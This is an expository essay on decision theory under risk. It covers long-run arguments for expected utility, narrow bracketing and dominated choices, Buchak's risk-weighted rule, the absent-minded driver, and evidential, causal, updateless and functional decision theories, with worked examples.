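In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked why probabilities should guide a choice that nobody can repeat, if they matter only because they show up as proportions in the long run. He imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. He should clearly draw from the first pack, but he will draw only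 once, so he can't justify that choice by how often it would succeed.

Peirce argued that reasoning about probability depends on concern for other people. A man who cared only about himself would have no long run to appeal to, but if he identifies his interests with those of an unlimited community, he can appeal to the risky choices its members will go on making indefinitely. Few people who prefer the red pack seem to need such a reason; they prefer it because it gives the man a better chance.

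Peirce's case is a problem for Thalos's condition because the single draw cannot be a faithful sample, yet the probabilities plainly matter. She could say that the red pack is the better instrument because it is less likely to fail, but then she too would be relying on probabilities without repetition. Repeated play therefore can't be the only reason probabilities matter. The case doesn't establish expected utility, since almost any sensible rule favours the larger chance of the better of two prizes.

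Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about preferences between gambles that someone plays once, so anyone who accepts them has a reason to maximise expected utility in the single case. That reason does not depend on taking a long-run perspective on single events, although Wedell and Böckenholt describe expected utility as resting on that premise and Thalos assumes something similar. The objection from the short run is therefore much stronger against expected money than against expected utility.

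Some writers applied long-run reasoning only to long-run choices. Latané (1959) suggested that someone who makes many choices with cumulative effects should pick the strategy most likely to leave her with the greatest wealth at the end. He said the rule would not apply to a unique choice, such as whether to risk one's whole fortune and life.

### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, whose prize keeps doubling without limit, led Bernoulli to the idea of utility and has also been the main test case for arguments about the short run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payout, since there is a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, and so on without end.

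In 1981 the psychologist Lola Lopes used the St. Petersburg game to question whether long-run averages should govern short-run choices. According to Wedell and Böckenholt, she simulated a hundred businesses that sold the game for $100 per play. Because each business charged a finite price for a game with an infinite expected payout, it should eventually fail. But after a million sales each, 90 of the hundred were still in profit.

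In this example, the average payout over N games is typically around log₂N dollars, which is about $10 for a thousand games and $20 for a million. It would typically take around 10³⁰ games for the average to reach the $100 price.

Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983), in *Risk*, replied to Lopes that a seller who accepts less than the game's expected payout can still be maximising expected utility. Her example counts against maximising expected money, which nobody in the dispute defended as a general rule. A simple calculation supports them. If the seller can pay out at most 2²⁰ dollars, or about $1 million, games with prizes up to that limit contribute $20 to the expected payout and all longer games together contribute $1. At a price of $100, the seller makes an average profit of $79 a game. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, made a similar point from the buyer's side, arguing that no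 rational person would believe the promised payoff.

*Risk* offers a psychological explanation for the choices of Samuelson's colleague, based on a shift in the point from which people judge gains and losses. Rabin later gave a similar explanation.

Thalos first developed the idea of capitalization for the St. Petersburg game. Thalos and Richardson (2013), in *Capitalization in the St. Petersburg Game*, ask why nobody offers the game and why few people would pay more than about $4 to play. They argue that the gamble is part of a different series for each side. A casino deals with all comers, so it faces an unlimited series of games whose average payout keeps rising. A customer can afford only a limited number of games and may run out of money before a large prize arrives.

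For the casino, the strength of this argument depends on the price it charges. The average payout typically rises above $10 after about a thousand games, which a casino could sell in a day. In practice, it would never rise above $100, as Lopes's businesses show.

Thalos and Richardson simulated players who kept paying the fee until they were at least $1 ahead, and recorded the deepest debt each player reached. This debt averaged under $100 at a fee of $4, about $1,000 at $6, about $5,000 at $8 and more than $100,000 at $11. They conclude that someone with $2,000 should not treat the game as a way to make money at $8, because she can expect to need more than that before she breaks even.

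The average debt is a poor guide to her chances, though. At $6 a game, a quarter of players get ahead in their first game by winning $8 or more. The average is high because a minority of players have very long losing runs. A customer with $2,000 needs to know her probability of ruin, the chance that she will run out of money. Expected utility can also give the opposite advice, since someone with $2,000 and logarithmic utility would pay $8 for a game.

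Even so, Thalos and Richardson are right that a person can't count on the long-run average of a series if she will have to drop out of it early. Thalos extends the point to gambles with a child's life. She thinks nobody can use such gambles to come out ahead, because a single loss ends the series.

### Which choices belong together

If single-choice evaluation falls short because it ignores the rest of a plan, an obvious remedy is to give the whole plan an expected utility. Savage had already suggested treating a policy as one decision. Thalos replies that this leaves several questions open. Should a person take her decisions one at a time, or may she bundle them, and by what rule? May she later reconsider a decision? Can a bundle include the decisions of different people?

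The first question is whether to bracket choices narrowly, deciding each in isolation, or broadly, deciding several by their combined outcome. In Thalos's example, switching from narrow to broad bracketing reverses a gambler's ranking of two games, Left and Right, though her goal and the odds stay the same. She has $500, cares only about reaching $1,000 and can play at $50 a time. If she considers a single play, Left gives her a 10% chance of success, because a $900 prize would take her to $1,350, while Right gives her no chance, because it can't take her above $610. If she considers ten plays of the same game together, Right succeeds 62% of the time and Left 52%.

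She can do better by planning to switch. Working backward from the tenth play (a method called dynamic programming) shows that she should begin with Right and change to Left if the first two plays both pay only $60. The best plan of this kind succeeds about 69% of the time. So the best plan sometimes uses Left, even though choosing Left on all ten plays is worse than choosing Right on all ten. This supports Thalos's claim that the value of a choice depends on the choices around it. But the calculation uses only expected utility, applied to plans for ten plays instead of to a single play.

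Thalos goes too far when she says that theories like expected utility theory give no guidance on how decisions should fit together over time. Expected utility ranks every plan for making a group of choices once someone has decided which choices to consider together, but it includes no rule for deciding that. Savage acknowledged this gap when he could not say how to isolate a small decision problem from the rest of a person's life.

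Her second question is harder to settle by scoring plans. She mentions Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day, and they would be paid before the time came to drink it. The plan of intending to drink and then drinking is well worth a day's illness, but by the afternoon, drinking would only make them ill. If they can foresee changing their mind, they may be unable to form the intention at all. Expected utility favours the plan at midnight and refusal in the afternoon, and someone has to decide which evaluation the person should act on.

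One response is to treat a person as a series of players, each in charge for a short time, and to analyse her life as a game between them. Thalos objects that this repeats the original mistake, because each player's decisions would again stand alone. This objection seems hasty, since in a game each player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do. Thalos's stronger objection is that the method doesn't fit Samuelson's colleague, because he gave both his answers in the same conversation.

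Peirce's solution to the single case is relevant again to the third question, since he in effect bundled one person's choices with everyone else's. An insurer's customers similarly pool their risks. Thalos offers no rule of her own for any of these cases. She doubts that a purely formal theory could provide one, but leaves her argument for that doubt to another occasion.

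## Risk-averse choosers facing a series of gambles

Expected utility theory does not specify which choices a person should consider together. Someone who considers too few together can lose money and get nothing in return. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1981 with two choices on a single sheet of paper. One was between $240 for certain and a 25% chance of $1,000, and 84% of people took the certain $240. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the risk. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) explain in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* that each answer seems reasonable on its own, but together they are worse than the two rejected options.

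| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gain, risky loss | +$240 | −$760 | 73% |
| Risky gain, certain loss | +$250 | −$750 | 3% |

The unpopular combination leaves the chooser $10 better off whether the outcome is good or bad. The popular one is dominated, so nobody who prefers more money has a reason to pick it. A combination is dominated if another available one gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amounts.

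Tversky and Kahneman had predicted the result from prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose. Here the participants applied each attitude to one choice at a time.

### Who can end up with a dominated combination

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that almost anyone who brackets narrowly can make this kind of mistake. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is the mean of a gamble minus the certain amount that the person considers equally good. Write π(L) for her premium on a gamble L, and L + s for the same gamble with a fixed sum s added to every outcome. If

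|π(L) − π(L + s)| > d

for some L and s, then there is a pair of independent choices in which she picks a combination that is worse by d than another one she could have had. The proof assumes only that she can compare any two gambles, prefers more money and has a certain equivalent for each gamble. It doesn't assume that she maximises expected utility.

Someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility can make the mistake with Samuelson's toss.

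1. She can have the toss or a certain $39. The toss is worth $39.23 to her, because √(1,200 × 900) = 1,039.23, so she takes the toss.
2. She must also accept either an even chance of losing $300 or $600, or a certain loss of $470. The gamble is the same toss with $500 taken off each outcome. To her it is as bad as losing $470.85, so she takes the certain loss.
3. Together, her answers give her an even chance of losing $270 or $570. The opposite answers would have given her an even chance of losing $261 or $561.

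She keeps one toss and pays $20 to get rid of the other, though she could have done the same for $11 of expected money. She pays more because she is more cautious when she imagines herself $500 poorer. She maximises expected utility in each choice, so the $9 loss is due to the bracketing alone.

Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion can evaluate gambles one by one without risking a dominated combination, because their risk premium never changes with wealth. Rabin and Weizsäcker found that everyone else can choose a dominated combination if they give any weight to scoring their choices one by one, even if they also score them by the combined outcome.

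In a London experiment, 190 people, mostly students, faced Tversky and Kahneman's choices with the dollar amounts changed to pounds and divided by a hundred. Of the 53 who made the two choices separately for real money, 28% picked the dominated combination. Another 45 saw the four possible combinations as a single choice, and none picked it. In a survey of American households with large imaginary stakes, the same change in presentation reduced the share from 66% to 6%.

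More people bracket narrowly than pick a dominated combination, since many narrow bracketers have attitudes to risk that don't lead them into this mistake. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 89% of the survey's respondents bracketed narrowly. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function, but a cruder comparison also suggests that narrow bracketing is common. They gave two groups the same overall set of options, split up differently, and calculated that broad bracketers of any kind could account for at most a third of the choices. Skill at mathematics made no significant difference.

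Not every dominated choice comes from bracketing, though. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, 29% of people preferred an equal chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even to an equal chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100, with both combinations spelled out. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* reports stronger results from three experiments in which people divided budgets instead of choosing between two gambles. In these experiments, 85% to 100% of the subjects failed the test for broad bracketing. A person who takes only some account of her other choices also fails this test, so the subjects who failed didn't necessarily all make each choice in isolation.

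### One gamble or many in experiments

Bracketing also affects how people respond to repetition. In an experiment cited by Rabin and Weizsäcker, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) found that people's willingness to make a risky investment can depend on whether they see it alone or as part of a portfolio. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked three groups about Samuelson's bet. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a replication whose plan was fixed in advance, repeated the question.

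| Group | Would take one toss | Would take a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Evening MBA students | 64% | 75% |
| Coffee shop customers | 43% | 66% |
| Undergraduates | 77% | 50% |
| Replication | 25% | 49% |

In the replication, the share of people willing to invest also rose, from 30% when they considered one project to 47% when they considered 25. Some people therefore do show the colleague's pattern, but many don't. Half the people in the replication turned down a hundred tosses that together had a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, and Benartzi and Thaler's undergraduates liked the bundle less than the single toss.

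Misjudged odds explain much of this. Benartzi and Thaler offered undergraduates a real bundle of 150 gambles, with an average gain of $6 and about a 1 in 300 chance of any loss. Only 49% accepted, and on average the undergraduates put the chance of a loss at one in four. When people saw a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. *The neural correlates of risky decision making across short and long runs* makes the related point that people given a description of one play must work out the distribution of totals before they can maximise an expectation over the bundle. The percentages in the table therefore depend on people's arithmetic as well as their attitudes to risk.

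*Choice Bracketing revisited* describes another experiment, which is closer to everyday life because the results arrived over time. People could bet on each of five days, with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. Those who decided about all five days at once were more likely to take the first day's bet than those who decided only about the first day, although both groups knew about all five bets.

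### Buchak's rule for bundles

People who understand the odds can still prefer a hundred tosses to one, and the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows them to. Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, and pₖ is the chance of getting xₖ or something better. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. Someone whose r(p) is below p gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probabilities, so she can be risk-averse even if every dollar is worth the same to her. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p².

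Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies this example to Samuelson's colleague, counting each dollar as 1. One toss scores

−100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −25

Two tosses can end at −$200, $100 or $400, so they score

−200 + (3/4)² × 300 + (1/4)² × 300 = −12.5

and three tosses score

−300 + (7/8)² × 300 + (1/2)² × 300 + (1/8)² × 300 = +9.4

| Tosses in the bundle | Risk-weighted value | Value per toss |
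|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.40 | $3.10 |
| 10 | $236 | $23.60 |
| 100 | $4,155 | $41.50 |
| 1,000 | $47,324 | $47.30 |

(Thoma prints $4,004.56 for a hundred tosses, which seems to be a slip.)

Squaring the chance of reaching some total gives the chance that two separate plays of the whole bundle would both reach it. So a person with this r values a bundle at the average result of the worse of two plays. That value rises because the mean grows by $50 with every toss, while the worse play falls short of the mean by an average of about $85 times the square root of the number of tosses. From the third toss on, the mean exceeds this shortfall. Buchak proved a general version of this result, in which the value per gamble approaches the gamble's expected utility as the number of repetitions grows.

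The rule reproduces the answers of Samuelson's colleague, who refused one toss but wanted a hundred. It does so at every level of wealth, which is impossible under Samuelson's theorem for anyone who maximises expected utility. The rule breaks the step in his proof from refusing another toss after every possible result to refusing to add that toss to the bundle in advance. After two tosses, someone who follows the rule is $200 down, $100 up or $400 up, and in each case she would refuse a third toss because it is worth −$25 to her. But before the first toss, she values a bundle of three about $22 more than a bundle of two.

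Stefánsson shows that the charge that she is irrational depends on a principle called Event-Wise Dominance. Under this principle, if someone can divide up the possibilities so that she prefers one option to another in every part, she should prefer that option overall. Here the parts are the possible results of the first two tosses. She prefers two tosses to three in each part, so under the principle she should prefer two tosses overall.

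A weaker principle, State-Wise Dominance, applies only when each part of the division settles the outcome. Almost nobody disputes it, but it doesn't rule out the colleague's choices. Each part must specify how the third coin lands, and when it lands in his favour, he is glad to have the extra toss. Tversky and Bar-Hillel, who had put Samuelson's argument into axioms, didn't separate the two principles and called their assumptions unobjectionable.

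Stefánsson gives a lottery in which violating Event-Wise Dominance looks sensible. One of a hundred tickets will win, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If someone knows that the winning ticket is among the first 34, she may well choose B, because it guarantees her $2,400 while A might leave her with nothing. If she knows that it is one of the others, both options pay nothing. If she doesn't know which group it is in, she will probably get nothing either way, and she may prefer A for its larger prize. This is the pattern in Allais's puzzle. Anyone who already considers it reasonable has rejected Event-Wise Dominance, so an argument that assumes the principle begs the question against them.

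The principle may still have force. Stefánsson shows that one argument that moderate risk aversion is irrational rests on a premise that moderately risk-averse people reject, but this leaves open whether they are right to reject it. Their preferences also put them at a practical disadvantage when they learn the results of some gambles before choosing others.

### Gambles offered one at a time

*Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?* points out that in most experiments on repeated gambles, people commit to a single answer that covers every play. Outside the laboratory, people usually face gambles one at a time. Thoma therefore imagines that the colleague faces his toss once a day for a hundred days. If he follows Buchak's rule with squared weights and learns each result before the next day's choice, what he chooses depends on how he plans.

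A naive chooser follows whatever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether he will stick to it. If he compares taking all the remaining tosses with taking none, he accepts for 98 days. He then abandons the plan and stops, because the last two tosses together are worth −$12.50.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will later want and plans around it. He knows he will refuse the toss on the last day, whatever has happened before, because a single toss is worth −$25 to him. That makes the toss on the day before effectively a single toss too, so he refuses it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so he never plays. It also applies to someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the toss at every level of wealth.

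A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so he takes all hundred tosses, even on days when he would rather not.

| Chooser | Tosses accepted | Value to him on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 98 | $4,063 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | $0 |
| Resolute | 100 | $4,155 |

Because he foresees his own later choices, the sophisticated chooser gets almost none of the plan's benefit, while the naive one does almost as well as if he had kept to the plan. The sophisticated chooser would pay up to $4,155 on the first day for a contract that forced him to play. Someone who maximises expected utility would pay for such a contract only if she expected to change her mind or lose her nerve.

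Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, argues that the sophisticated chooser is nevertheless the rational one. He treats the colleague as a hundred "time-slices", each of whom decides about one toss. Each time-slice can hope, and even intend, that the later ones will accept, but cannot choose for them. In his example, someone who orders a vegan dinner two weeks ahead makes it awkward for their later self to eat something else, but doesn't choose what to eat on the night.

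The first time-slice would accept if he could count on the others to accept too, since the toss would then be part of an attractive bundle. The last one prefers to refuse whatever the others have done, like a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating although all would do better if they all cooperated. The last one's refusal removes the reason for the one before him to accept, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson compares the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly ruin a shared pasture.

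If he is right, taking a long-term view doesn't help the colleague, who can consider all hundred tosses and still refuse today's because he can't accept the other ninety-nine today.

The tragedy arises only if he learns the results as he goes along. If the results are withheld until after his choice on the hundredth day, he makes that choice while holding up to 99 unsettled tosses. Stefánsson notes that he is then choosing between a smaller and a larger bundle. If he holds even one unsettled toss, adding another improves his position, so he accepts. Reasoning backward from there, he accepts every day. Thoma says that a sophisticated chooser refuses every toss whether or not he learns the results along the way, but this is true only if he ignores the unsettled tosses he has already accepted. A sophisticated chooser could therefore avoid the tragedy by arranging not to learn the results until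 the end.

Backward reasoning also works only if there is a last day. Thoma points out that if there is always a good enough chance of several more tosses, even a sophisticated chooser can accept each one, and she considers this the more realistic case. But he can also refuse them all. If he expects to refuse every later toss, today's is again a single toss worth −$25, so refusing every day is as stable as accepting every day.

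### Whether resolute choice is rational

Many critics of expected utility have defended resolute choice because it lets them keep their preferences without paying for contracts to bind themselves. Stefánsson rejects it, holding that it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time. He also argues that anyone who accepts resoluteness within one life should accept it between people. A person's last time-slice has no more control over the earlier ones than one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has over another, so if the last time-slice ought to keep to the plan, a player in that game ought to cooperate. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier accept something like this conclusion, but most people who find resolute choice attractive would not.

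In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) replies that a person's more basic desires are a better standard for judging whether they act rationally than their preferences between gambles, which can misrepresent those desires. On the hundredth day the colleague prefers to refuse the toss, but accepting it may serve his desire for money just as well, so he need not be acting against his own ends when he follows the plan.

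This reply also suggests why his case differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner cares about his own sentence, while the time-slices all want money for the same person. Stefánsson considers such differences irrelevant because no time-slice can choose for another. But a person who can't control his later choices can still have a reason, when the time comes, to do what he planned.

Stefánsson accepts that his chooser does worse, by the chooser's own standards, than he might have done with other preferences. He thinks this gives the chooser no reason to change those preferences if such situations are rare enough. That condition is in tension with his reason for thinking the puzzle matters, which is that people face favourable gambles throughout their lives.

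### Thoma's objection from the long run

Thoma argues that both expected utility and its rivals have difficulty accounting for people who are cautious about small gambles but relaxed about large bundles of them. Buchak's rule, one of these rivals, seems to do better than expected utility, which is part of its appeal. But according to Thoma, this advantage disappears once a person sees each small gamble as one of many she will face in her life.

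Thoma's argument assumes that the person is resolute. It also relies on James Joyce's condition that a person may use a small decision problem only if she has good reason to think she would reach the same answer in the full problem. Thoma extends the full problem to include every choice the person will make. A resolute follower of Buchak's rule who considers a hundred tosses together accepts them all, so she cannot justify refusing one because it is unattractive alone. As more gambles enter the calculation, the value of each approaches its expected utility. For small stakes, she ends up choosing almost as though she had maximised expected utility from the start.

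The effect extends to choices in unrelated parts of life. In Thoma's example, a commuter can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the train has the same odds and utilities as Samuelson's toss, she cycles when she plans two days together but takes the train when she plans three. She would also switch to the train if she planned two days' travel together with one equally risky choice of restaurant, although her lunch has no effect on her journey.

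Thoma adds that the colleague was probably already gambling every day by holding retirement savings in stocks. This point can matter more than she suggests. Suppose the change in his savings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,500 and is independent of the toss. Under the squared rule, one toss is then worth about +$46 to him, instead of the −$25 it is worth on its own, so he should accept it even if nobody ever offers him another. A standard deviation of only $100 would be enough.

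This version of the objection doesn't need resolute choice, because the colleague already holds the risk on his savings when he decides. It also prevents the tragedy, because if he would accept the last toss on its own, there is no refusal to carry back to the earlier tosses. To preserve the colleague's answers, a defender of Buchak's rule must either explain why the colleague may leave his savings out of the calculation or give him a much more cautious risk function r.

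A defender could instead drop one of Thoma's premises, and say that rationality permits any choice of time horizon or that it doesn't require people to keep to their plans. Thoma replies that the rule then gives very little guidance. The same person, with the same r, could accept all the tosses, refuse them all or take only some, depending on how she grouped them. Buchak intended r to describe a steady trait, how prudent or adventurous a person is. But if a very cautious person accepts the tosses because she looks far ahead, and a bolder one refuses them because she looks at one day at a time, r no longer predicts who takes risks.

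Stefánsson's analysis partly answers this. If rational people are never resolute, the colleague refuses every toss whether he considers one day or a hundred, so his behaviour is predictable after all. This answer works when the series has a known end and the results arrive along the way, but not when the results are sealed or the person's savings are uncertain.

A different defence of everyday caution appeals to how losses feel. Rabin and Weizsäcker describe a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which people react to gains and losses as news about what they will be able to afford. Someone who gets a hundred separate results may suffer about fifty pieces of bad news, while someone who hears only the total probably gets one piece of good news. On this view, it can be rational to refuse tosses that pay out daily and accept the same tosses as a bundle. The defence doesn't cover the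 dominated combinations in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments, because those results arrived together. It also implies that the colleague's caution depends on what he counts as an outcome, which expected utility can accommodate without Buchak's r.

Thoma confines her conclusion to small stakes. If the colleague with uncertain savings could win $20,000 or lose $10,000 on one toss, a hundred times the original stakes, the gamble would be worth about −$2,080 under the squared rule, and he would refuse it. His savings vary too little, relative to these stakes, to make the gamble acceptable. Buchak's rule and expected utility can therefore still give different answers about the few gambles that are large compared with everything else in a person's life, even if they give the same answers about everyday choices such as lunch or the journey to work.

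## Choosing one rule for every instance

The sophisticated follower of Buchak's rule works backward from the last toss and ends up taking none of the tosses he wanted. An expected-utility maximiser can work backward without this loss if she remembers what has happened and her preferences stay the same, because choosing the best option at each step then gives her the best plan. Her step-by-step choices can fall short of the best plan when she can't tell the instances apart, or when other people respond to her rule as well as to her acts.

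### Working backward

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method that gives the best plan for Thalos's two games, in the 1950s. It starts with the last choice and finds the best act in every situation that could arise by then. Those results give the values for scoring the choice before, and so on back to the start. Each act gets credit for the situations it may lead to:

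V(s) = max over acts a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here, s is the present situation, s′ is a situation that may follow it, and the value V of a final outcome is its utility.

Suppose a potter can pay $10 for a permit to sell at Saturday's market. The permit has no other use and she can't resell it. On Saturday she will see the weather before deciding whether to open a stall, which would earn $60 if it is dry and lose $20 if it rains. The chance of rain is 50%, and she values every dollar equally.

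1. On a dry Saturday she should open the stall, which is worth $60. On a wet one she should stay at home, which is worth nothing.
2. Holding the permit is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = $30.
3. Buying the permit is worth 30 − 10 = $20, so she should buy it.

Taken alone, buying the permit just loses $10. The permit has instrumental value, like Thalos's car tyre, because of what it lets her do later.

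The calculation depends on correctly predicting the potter's later choices. If she would open the stall even in the rain, the permit is worth only $10 after its cost. If she would be too nervous ever to open it, buying the permit wastes $10.

Working backward finds the best plan for an expected-utility maximiser because the expected utility of a plan is an average over the situations it may lead to. Improving her choice in one situation raises the average without affecting the other situations. Buchak's rule lacks this property because the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among all the plan's outcomes. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that it makes no difference whether an expected-utility maximiser with perfect recall decides in advance or as she goes along.

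### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein imagined a driver in a bar, planning his trip home. To get home, which has a utility of 4, he must take the second highway exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a utility of 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel, with a utility of 1. The two junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore can't plan to continue once and then exit, because whatever rule he chooses will apply at both junctions.

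If he can't randomise, his best rule is to continue, which takes him to the motel. With a suitable coin he can do better. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver then gets home 2/9 of the time, reaches the motel 4/9 of the time and takes the disastrous exit 1/3 of the time. Only absent-mindedness of this kind can make a random rule better than every fixed one.

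Suppose he has no coin and has planned to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He now has a reason to drop his plan, even though he always knew he would reach a junction and he still wants the same things.

A coin doesn't remove the problem. Under the best rule he reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so he should believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he can choose a new p for this junction and any later one, he will maximise

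0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

The answer is p = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original rule. But if he reasons this way at every junction, he will continue with probability 1/3 throughout and average only 1 per trip.

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations in the bar and at the junction differ but do not conflict. They argue that the driver at a junction controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction.

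- If he continues now, he can expect 2 from the first junction and 1 from the second, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.
- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

Since the two acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein responded that this is one reasonable way to model the driver, but not the only one. They asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will reason identically at the next junction. They also considered the version without a coin more striking, and the reply works less well there because the driver has a reason to abandon either plan. If he plans to continue, he has a reason to exit, as before. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first junction, so he should continue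 just this once and then exit at the next junction to get home, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes.

Even when the driver can use a coin, a bad plan can pass the test that Aumann and colleagues propose. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who plans always to exit has no reason to continue at one intersection, because he expects to exit at the next and get 0. He therefore gets 1, although always continuing would give him 2. Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. Their test shows why he can stick to the best rule, but he still has to find that rule by calculating in the bar.

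Later work has kept both approaches in use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) searches for good strategies by assigning a separate player to each set of situations the agent can't tell apart. For *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan ran an experiment that asked people for their strategies at the planning stage and again at the action stage. They found systematic inconsistencies in four versions of the experiment, with ten sets of parameters. People evidently reason differently at the two stages, but this doesn't settle which stage should govern the choice.

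Ordinary organisations can face a problem like the driver's. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from the 1950s in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share its interests but can't tell each other what they have done. If headquarters has to keep its instructions simple, it may have to give every agent the same rule. It should then judge that rule by what happens when all the agents follow it.

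### Setting the act or setting the rule

Some decision theories always evaluate the rule rather than the individual choice. Philosophers usually explain the difference with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers someone an opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box.

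Evidential decision theory scores an act by what she should expect after learning that she has chosen it. Taking one box is worth $990,000 by this measure, and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one in either case.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use causal diagrams to separate these theories from ones that choose a rule. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves its causes unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues add a variable for the agent's decision rule, with one arrow to her decision and, in Newcomb's problem, another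 to the prediction.

She should take both boxes if she intervenes on the decision, because the prediction stays the same, but only one if she intervenes on the rule, because that changes the prediction too. The absent-minded driver's diagram has a similar structure. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) represents absent-mindedness as one decision rule with arrows to several decisions. Aumann and colleagues' driver sets a single decision without changing the rule, while the driver in the bar sets the rule.

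Updateless decision theory chooses the rule that looks best before any observations. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in the second if he predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Once the agent sees the million, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. Agents who reason this way usually find the second box empty, and they average $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to leaving the $1,000 when the second box is full, they would average $990,010. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 without binding herself in advance, because she follows the rule that looked best before she saw the boxes.

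She resembles a resolute chooser, except that she follows the plan she would have made, whether or not she actually made one. Critics can fairly object that she can see the million and is still giving up $1,000. Her defenders can answer that people who follow her rule nearly always see the million, while people who take both boxes rarely do. The two sides disagree about whether a rational choice is the best act in her actual situation or the act required by the rule that does best across all the situations she might have faced.

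In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent chooses as though she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. This matters when she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with the same source code as her own.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
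| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

An updateless causal theorist defects because physically changing her own rule wouldn't change her opponent's. A functional decision theorist cooperates because both rules come from the same code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that functional decision theory has a serious gap, since nobody can yet specify how an agent would learn what changes when a procedure's output changes. They think an updateless version of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute.

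For the absent-minded driver, updateless theory recommends continuing with probability 2/3, as Wei Dai noted in the post *the absent minded driver*. One reader replied with a calculation that scores each rule from the junction, using the belief about location that the rule implies. It gives a probability of about 0.53. The reader explained that the calculation counts a trip past both junctions twice, although the trip pays out only once.

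| Driver's reasoning | Chance of continuing | Average utility per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule chosen in the bar | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Rule scored from the junction | 0.53 | 1.28 |
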